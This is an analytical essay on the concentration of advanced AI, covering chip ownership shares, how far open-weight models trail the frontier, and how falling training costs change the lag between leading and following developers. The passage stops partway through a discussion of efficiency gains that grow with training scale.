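# How embargoes, efficiency breakthroughs and plateaus change who controls advanced AI

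## Who owns advanced AI: the terms and the measures

Owning advanced artificial intelligence involves owning the chips, the trained models that run on them, the knowledge of how to make such models, and the right to use them or stop others from using them. Whether a few actors or many control the technology depends on which of these one counts. Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power. But a handful of Chinese companies publish models that anyone may download, and in 2026 these trail the best American models by roughly four to eight months.

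Who controls advanced AI can also change. A state can block chip sales to another state, a new method can cut the cost of training a model, or progress can level off so that the biggest spender gains little by spending more. Or one firm can pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. Most of these events can either concentrate control or spread it. An embargo keeps chips from a rival but also gives it a reason to build its own chip industry. A cheaper training method helps both newcomers and incumbents.

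### What an AI system consists of

Today's most capable systems are mostly large neural networks that take in and produce text, computer code and images. American examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini; Chinese examples include DeepSeek's V4, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. To train a model, a developer starts with a network whose internal numbers are random, feeds it an enormous body of text, and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards useful answers and successful work on tasks. The final numbers are the model's *weights*, which can be stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer.

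*Inference* is running a finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. It uses the same kinds of chips as training. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, is the source of much of what outsiders know about who has how many chips. *Compute* means both the computing operations and the chips that supply them. *Methods* are everything else a developer has to know, including how to lay out the network, which data to use and in what order, and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. The *frontier* is the most capable models at a given date.

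Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design their own. Most designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, which prints the circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan does this for the leading American designs. The most advanced foundries depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Every leading AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory stacked next to the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's position in AI, lists lithography, HBM and the packaging step that joins memory to processor as the bottlenecks on global AI chip production. At each of these steps, one to three companies could halt production,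 either by their own choice or on a government's orders.

### Concentrated, diffuse, and what counts as a change

In a *concentrated regime*, only a few actors can build or run systems near the frontier, and others cannot follow soon. In a *diffuse regime*, many independent actors can build or run such systems. Start-ups that all rent from the same cloud company are not independent in this sense, because they would lose access if that company stopped renting to them.

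"Soon" is harder to define. It is usually measured by the *lag*, the time a follower needs to reach what the leader could already do. There is no agreed lag at which a regime stops being diffuse, and there probably should not be one. Six months is a short wait for a firm that wants software to handle its invoices, but it may be a long time for an army, or for a leader that can use it to become impossible to catch.

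A *transition* is a lasting move from one regime to the other in at least one layer of ownership, so one striking release is not enough. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish it for download within two weeks. The model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a reset of the race. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested the same model on hacking tasks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models. To call a transition, one would want the lag to stay short over several generations of models and on more than one kind of task.

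### Five layers of ownership

Ownership of advanced AI can be split into five layers: chips, model weights, methods, access to use, and the legal power to cut off access. An actor can hold one layer without the others. Anthropic holds some of the most valuable weights in the world but owns almost none of the chips that run them. A hospital that downloads a Chinese model holds its weights but doesn't know how to train a better one.

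The split builds on Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, which separates three things people tend to conflate: the concentration of *development* (how few organisations make the leading models), of *service provision* (how few companies host the models and sell access to them), and of *control* (who decides what the systems do from hour to hour). He argues that these can vary independently. Three firms might develop all the good models and license them to a thousand hosts, or a few hosts might serve a billion users who each set the model to a different task. Barnett concluded that development was becoming concentrated, that service provision was consolidating, based on moderately strong evidence, and that control remained spread across many users.

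A reader objected that the three form a chain of dependence. Whoever owns the models and the hardware can cut everyone else off, and would do so when it mattered most, so users have "control" only for as long as the owner allows it. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, yet lets customers run what they like because it depends on their payments. He added that contracts and law could bind a host still more tightly, just as a bank holds an account but may not spend the money in it. He conceded that control might turn out to have been concentrated all along, for instance because a government could nationalise the companies at any time. In his view, that would be a factual mistake and would not invalidate the framework.

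I think looking only at commercial motives answers the objection too easily, because the party that cuts off access may not be the one that earns the rent. In June 2026, according to the National Law Review, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter ordering it to suspend foreign access to its two newest models. Anthropic's dependence on its customers did not protect them, which is why I treat legal power as a separate layer.

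Each layer can also be concentrated among firms, among states, or both, and one kind of concentration can change without the other. If an American court broke each of the five largest chip owners into ten companies, concentration among firms would fall steeply but the American share would stay the same. A country's share also depends on how chips are assigned to countries. Epoch AI assigns them by the owner's nationality, while Europe 2031 counts data centres by location, so a Microsoft site in Norway is American in the first count and European in the second. Both counts are valid, because the US government has authority over the company and the Norwegian government has authority over the site.

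### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These companies are the *hyperscalers*, the few that own very large cloud data centres. Epoch measures compute in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

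Epoch's other publications are consistent with the 71%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives "over 70%" for the same five companies and about a quarter of the world total for Google alone, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta at around 10%, which leaves a bit more than a third for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because all these numbers come from one dataset. Epoch builds it from company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and says that it does not capture every chip owner. Any missing chips probably belong to smaller owners, which would make the five companies' true share somewhat lower. I trust the direction of the change more than the exact percentage.

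China's share was just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any single top American hyperscaler, and it had fallen over time. This figure is more fragile than the 71%, for several reasons:

- It leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with over $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia. With a Chinese total of about a million H100-equivalents, 100,000 chips would add a tenth at most.
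- It leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, for which Epoch offers no estimate.
- It depends on the unit. Measured in gigawatts of power, as Europe 2031 does, China's share is 11.5%, because Chinese hardware draws more electricity for the same work.
- It undervalues chips suited to inference.

The last of these could matter most. Nvidia designed the H20 to sell in China under American export rules, with little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. Counting each H20 as one H100 would add about 1.3 million to the Chinese total, more than doubling it. That overcorrects, because many American-owned chips also have more memory bandwidth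 than the H100. Still, 5% is a reasonable figure for China's capacity to train models but too low for its capacity to run them. China remains far behind the United States on any of these measures, and domestic output will not soon change that. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Who uses the chips

Companies rent out some of the AI chips they own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* counts rented chips under the cloud company, not the tenant, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Finding out who does frontier work requires a separate estimate of chip use, which Epoch made for five developers in September 2026.

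| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how many chips were running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. Epoch AI concluded in May, from earlier and rougher numbers, that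 the five together probably used less than half. That still looks right, though the share could be slightly more than half. The rest goes to advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers, companies running downloaded models, and non-language AI.

The more interesting number is the growth rate. OpenAI has published its data-centre power for three years running: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024, 1.9 in 2025. Since chips also improved, its computing power rose about seventeenfold in two years, or roughly four times a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A developer that quadruples while the world triples gains a third in share every year, and Epoch works the example through for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Start them at 20%, and after *t* years their share is

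20% × (4/3)^*t*

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five.

Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. It extrapolates from only two or three data points, and OpenAI's own plans imply slower growth, perhaps 2.5 times a year in power through 2027. Spending on AI chips and data centres is also already approaching $1 trillion a year, so once the pair had used up everyone else's share, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole chip industry grew faster too. But for the next year or two, it is fairly clear that use is becoming more concentrated, and it may be doing so faster than ownership.

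Owners of computing sometimes rent it to their competitors. In 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The price, up to $15 billion a year, also covers part of a second site. On Barnett's account this is ordinary commerce, and so far it has been. But xAI trains a rival model, so the deal also gives a competitor control over access to part of Anthropic's computing.

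### How far behind the downloadable models are

Weights need a different measure because they are easy to copy. The public can use closed models only through the developer's own service or a licensed cloud, whereas anyone may download the weights of *open-weight models*. The measure is how far open-weight models trail the frontier. If they trailed by a week, the weights layer would be about as diffuse as it could get, but a ten-year lag would make it concentrated, however many people downloaded them.

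Several organisations have estimated this lag in 2026. Epoch AI did so for general ability. CAISI did so in May, in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), and again in July, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, covers only hacking. The newest estimate, also for hacking, is in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject.

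| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | best available on each day | general | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

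In the July CAISI rows, the lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of GLM-5.2, the model that matched it. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026 and matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking.

Part of the spread comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the best open-weight model available each day, it finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and counts the open model as level if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six on the same data.

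A larger part comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clear example. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which was fixed in advance and included private tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but not to tests they have never seen. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warned that the gap could be overstated, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded copy. CAISI ran the weights itself and first reproduced the developer's published score on a standard science test, so bad hosting is unlikely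 to explain the eight-month gap it found.

The eight-month lag that CAISI reports is a larger gap in ability than most people would infer from the number of months. CAISI estimates an ability θ*ᵢ* for each model *i* and a difficulty δ*ⱼ* for each test question *j*. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is the logistic curve, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly fourteen times as high.

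Such differences seem to disappear on tests where models score near the maximum. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics test and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, while GLM-5.2 was nominally ahead on another. But on PortBench, a non-public test of rewriting programs in a different language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

AISI's range of four to seven months has a similar source. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short, separate hacking problems. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. But if the pattern holds, open models are furthest behind on the long, unsupervised work that companies now pay most for.

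It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has narrowed in its series. In Epoch's general index it has widened slightly, from an average of three months over 2023–2025 to four in 2026, and Epoch's October estimate for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's July range. These differences could come from the April 2026 jump in closed frontier models, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, or from differences in how the two organisations measure the lag. AISI warned at the time of the jump that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat it. I do not think the published numbers can yet show which explanation is right.

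All these estimates may also understate the lag, because they compare only models that outsiders can test, and the leading American developers do not always release their best. The lag behind their in-house models must be at least as long as the published one. Overall, six months is a fair single estimate of the lag in general ability in mid-2026, and the widely quoted four months is probably too short.

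### Methods and legal power

Methods can't be counted directly, so the closest proxy is who produces notable models. Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the National Law Review, credits American organisations with 59 such models in 2025, Chinese ones with 35, and no other country with more than eight. The same article says the two countries together hold roughly 90% of frontier computing power. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reports a similar result, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of models. The know-how is therefore spread across a fair number of companies but very few countries. Much of the national AI that other governments fund starts from American or Chinese weights. The United Arab Emirates, for example, built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen.

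Legal power can't be measured in percentages either, only by which governments could stop a given user, and this differs by model. The US government can cut off anyone who relies on an American company's service. It has much less power over someone who has already downloaded a model's weights. The developer has little control at that point too. AISI points out that once weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

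### Concentrated by chips, diffuse by download

How concentrated ownership appears in 2025 and 2026 therefore depends on the measure. Five firms in one country own most of the chips, and their share is growing. Ownership looks diffuse when measured by downloadable weights, because anyone with an internet connection can get a model about as good as the best of half a year ago, and the leading downloadable models come from a country with about a twentieth of the world's AI compute.

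Both can be true because training one good model takes only a small part of the world's chips. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-5, from the previous August, took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵, a figure that Epoch labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150, so Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 five months later with less than a tenth of the computing.

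Anyone serving a large open-weight model to hundreds of millions of people needs data-centre chips as well as the weights. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights for free, then ran them on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips in the cloud. Most organisations that want to use such a model at scale will have to do something similar, and the biggest clouds belong to the companies that own 71% of the compute. By one count in the National Law Review, Chinese models handle about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software developers to whichever model they choose. That share is evidence that control over which model to use has spread, at least in one part of the market. It is weaker evidence of who could switch the models off, because a cloud provider can still cut off a user who holds the weights but rents the chips.

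## How falling costs change who can build a given model

The cost of training a model to a given standard has been falling for years, and Moonshot's near match of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the computing fits that pattern. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Both costs fell three- to fourfold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites these cases and argues that cheaper training benefits everyone, including the biggest spender, so it narrows the gap between developers much less than one might expect.

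### From dollars to performance

A developer turns money into a model in two steps. It buys or rents computing, so that an investment of *i* dollars yields a budget of *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ is hardware price-performance. Training then turns those operations into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is algorithmic efficiency. Putting one into the other gives

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

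Pilz and colleagues call the combined function *compute efficiency*, meaning the performance a developer gets for a given amount spent on training compute. By performance they mean something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A *capability* is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code. Performance tends to improve smoothly, but a capability can appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

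Both functions improve over time. Machine-learning chips have doubled the operations they perform per dollar about every two years, a 1.4-fold gain each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a similar figure of 1.5. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Multiplying the two gains implies that costs fall about 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold that the ImageNet prices imply.

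### The access effect and the performance effect

The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year. This *access effect* lets developers build models they could not afford before. The performance that a given investment buys also rises every year, for large and small budgets alike. This is the *performance effect*. On a graph of performance against investment, a single shift of the curve produces both effects. Unless performance has a ceiling, a method that helps newcomers also helps the leader, provided that both can use it.

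Pilz and colleagues describe how a hypothetical Capability X becomes available in turn to three kinds of actor: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose the large investor spends $100 million on a training run, the secondary actor $10 million and the individual $100,000. Training a model with X costs $420 million at first, more than any of them can spend, and the cost then falls 4.2-fold a year.

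After one year, X costs $100 million and the large investor trains it. If X is a sudden new capability, the large investor may have a monopoly for a while. The secondary actor can afford X about 1.6 years after the large investor, and the individual 4.8 years after. By then, $100 million buys the large investor a model that would have cost $100 billion in the year it first trained X. All three actors can now train X, but the large investor still outspends the others by as much as before.

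### How long a follower has to wait

The waiting times come from a short calculation. Let the follower's budget be *R* times smaller than the leader's, and let compute efficiency improve *g*-fold a year, so that the price of a given performance falls by a factor of *g*ᵀ in *T* years. The follower can afford what the leader has just built once *g*ᵀ = *R*, which gives

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, *g* is 4.2. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget trails by about 1.6 years, and one with a thousandth by 4.8 years. The lag depends only on the ratio of the budgets, not on their size or on how advanced the model is. As long as *R* and *g* don't change, the lag stays constant, so efficiency gains alone don't bring the follower any closer.

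### How fast algorithms improve

The weak point is *g*, because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who looked at language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only *pre-training*, the long stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure with two others, one threefold and one fourfold. The three figures support each other less than they appear to, because one concerns the cost of running models.

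Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's, from December 2025, appears in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They describe a model's ability *C* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much ability a proportional increase in compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k* they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

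This result is very sensitive to *k*, which was estimated from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold one. Across the three generations, the uncertainty ranges from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used a more direct method in the same month. For each of several scores on a general index of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, then fits a line through them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average of the lines, weighted by the author's judgement, shows it falling about 60-fold.

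The median is a better measure than the average, which is pulled up by one score level with a rate of about 30,000-fold a year. When the author dropped two models that a critic thought were distorting the result, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the same critic raised other problems that affect both numbers. Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and newer "reasoning" models get part of their score by computing for longer on each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even so, the critic thought threefold was too low, and forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year. The author's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

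Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and estimates a rate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying each central estimate by 1.4 to account for hardware gives the following lags.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | *g* | Lag with a tenth of the budget | Lag with a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
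| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 8.4 | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
| Epoch AI, review | 10-fold | 14 | 0.9 years | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 22 | 0.7 years | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 84 | 0.5 years | 1.6 years |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of *g*, estimates of algorithmic progress that differ twentyfold give lags that differ only threefold. But if algorithms stopped improving and only chips got cheaper, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait almost seven years, and one with a thousandth would wait more than twenty.

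Slow progress is a serious possibility for some tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this limit on earlier models and checked it against later ones. On four of six tasks the old limit still described the new models well, which suggests that the same amount of compute did not produce much better scores than before. In mathematical reasoning, however, the limit kept rising.

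The estimates also differ in whether they count models trained by distillation, meaning on the outputs of another model. Ho and colleagues exclude these models, while MIRI includes them, reasoning that in practice followers learn from existing models. MIRI's choice is better for predicting how soon a real follower will catch up. Excluding them suits the model of Pilz and colleagues, in which each actor has only what it can train for itself. A figure near Epoch AI's tenfold seems reasonable to work with, and it puts a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget a little under a year behind.

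Kimi K2.5 allows a rough check. It took about eleven times fewer operations to train than GPT-5 and came out 5.7 months later. Hardware prices don't affect this comparison, so closing the gap in that time would take algorithmic progress of about 160-fold a year. Allowing two more months for Kimi's slightly lower score reduces this to about 42-fold, which is still above every central estimate in the table except MIRI's weighted average. One comparison can't settle the matter, especially when the GPT-5 figure is speculative. But Moonshot may well have had an advantage that the model leaves out, either because its methods were better than OpenAI's or because it could learn from models that others had already built.

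The cost of running models may be falling more slowly than the cost of training them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates, giving priority to one based on the cost of running models, and finds a gain of about 2.5-fold a year (plausible range 1.5- to 7.5-fold), excluding hardware improvements. If the difference is real, the ability to train a given model spreads faster than the ability to serve it to millions of people, which favours whoever owns the data centres.

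### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that budgets stay constant, but the leaders' budgets have grown quickly. GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020 became a reported $100 million or less for GPT-4 in 2023, or growth of up to 2.8-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth of hardware investment at 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about fivefold for the training compute of the largest models, which includes the gain from better chips. If the leader's budget grows *m*-fold a year while the follower's stays flat, the follower's wait for whatever the leader builds in year *s* is

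*T* = (ln *R* + *s* ln *m*) / ln *g*

With *m* at 2.5 and *g* at 4.2, each year's frontier takes the follower almost eight months longer to reach than the previous year's. If the follower's budget grows at the same rate as the leaders', the wait is ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *m*). For a tenfold smaller budget, that is about one year, down from 1.6 years on a fixed budget. Rising budgets therefore lengthen the lag only where the leaders' budgets rise faster than the follower's. Pilz and colleagues think leaders' budgets usually have risen faster, but expect that leaders can sustain this only for a limited time.

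The model also assumes that everyone can use an improvement as soon as anyone finds it. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of these details for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers and independent rediscovery. If this spread takes *d* years, the follower's lag grows by *d* years. If the leader can permanently do the same work with a third of the compute, the lag grows by about nine months at *g* = 4.2. Custom chips have a similar effect, since Google and Amazon probably pay less for their own hardware than their cloud customers do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that some methods save more in large training runs than in small ones, so *g* may be lower for small developers even when nothing is secret.

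However, the developer with secret methods need not be the biggest spender. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much performance each developer got from the same compute, after allowing for release date. By their estimates, Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. They also found weak evidence, not statistically significant, that developers of smaller models were more efficient. A follower with better methods than the leader can shorten its lag by as much as the same advantage would lengthen it if the leader had it.

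Data shortages can also either shorten or lengthen the lag. Larger training runs need more data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If all developers draw on the same public text, the leader runs out first, its extra compute improves its model less, and the lag shrinks. If the leader has data that nobody else can get, the follower may be unable to match its model with any amount of compute, and the formula no longer applies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and argues that better data explains much of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress. Data shortages therefore probably lengthen the lag today. Methods that learn more from less data, or that generate usable training data, would reduce the leader's data advantage.

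Even a short lag can also have large effects. In financial trading, a firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and in a lawsuit the side with the slightly better argument may win everything. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields even when their models are only marginally better. This dominance doesn't change the technical lag at first, but it reduces what the follower earns by catching up. If the leader puts its extra profit into the next training run, *R* rises and so does the lag.

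### Yesterday's capability spreads

Under the model, cheaper training makes older capabilities available to more developers but does not by itself remove the leader's advantage. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell fiftyfold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the frontier, meanwhile, the training compute of the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for roughly 80–90% of performance. The compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates, but scale remained the main driver of frontier gains when the researchers excluded many of those estimates. They also excluded reasoning models, so the result may describe the most recent systems less well.

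A model can still be dangerous after more capable ones exist. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover most dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments and companies time to prepare before others catch up. In cybersecurity, the leaders could use that time to find and repair weaknesses with their stronger models. In biology, a stronger model may not be able to produce a cure for a pathogen that a weaker one helped someone make.

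The access effect also weakens any law that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3- to 60-fold a year and warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Suppose a regulator supervises every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ today. A year later it would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ at the slow rate and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the fast one, and the regulator would have to lower its threshold to match to keep covering that model.

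## When an efficiency breakthrough spreads and when it stays with the leaders

The lag formula treats algorithmic progress as a smooth yearly rate that all developers share, which is a fair description of many small improvements adding up. In a breakthrough, one method, or a few released together, saves as much compute at once as the trend would have saved in years. If the training compute needed for a fixed result falls to a third each year, a method that saves 30% equals about four months of progress at that rate and hardly stands out, while one that saves 90% equals about two years.

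If every developer can use a new method immediately, their ranking doesn't change. If one developer keeps the method to itself, a 90% saving puts the others about 1.6 years further behind, assuming that everyone continues to benefit from cheaper chips. Most real cases fall between these two. Who gains depends on whether the inventor publishes the method, whether it saves as much in a small training run as in a large one, and whether it makes models cheaper to train or cheaper to run.

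### What publication gives away

Followers can use a published method without having to search for it themselves, and that search usually takes more computing than the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments, with similar ratios at Chinese companies. A follower with a detailed recipe can skip much of that experimentation, though it still needs some trial runs and engineers who can make the recipe work on its own chips.

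The effect of publishing a breakthrough also depends on who already knew about it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a series of cost-saving methods in 2024 and early 2025. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early-2025 analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, American firms had already found some of these methods and kept them secret. Publishing those methods helped only developers outside the leading group, so it narrowed the gap. Other methods were new to everyone, and American firms soon began adapting them. When a follower publishes a new method, the leader can use it too, and has more chips to use it on.

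### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Even a fully published method can favour the biggest spender. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions produced the efficiency gains in language models between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 study by Ho and others, the source of the threefold yearly rate, had estimated the total gain at 22,000-fold, which would mean that a developer in 2023 could match a model built with 2012 methods using one 22,000th of the compute.

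Gundlach and colleagues began with *ablations*, in which they replaced the components of a small modern language model one at a time with older equivalents and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, and the method for keeping track of word order. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together suggests that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, a leading design before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9.

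The researchers then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested:

- better training data, about threefold;
- mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, about twofold;
- better ways of splitting text into pieces, about 1.6-fold.

This brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that some methods save proportionally more compute in larger runs. They compared the LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward, with the transformer, introduced in 2017, which can relate any word in a passage directly to any other. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, with transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

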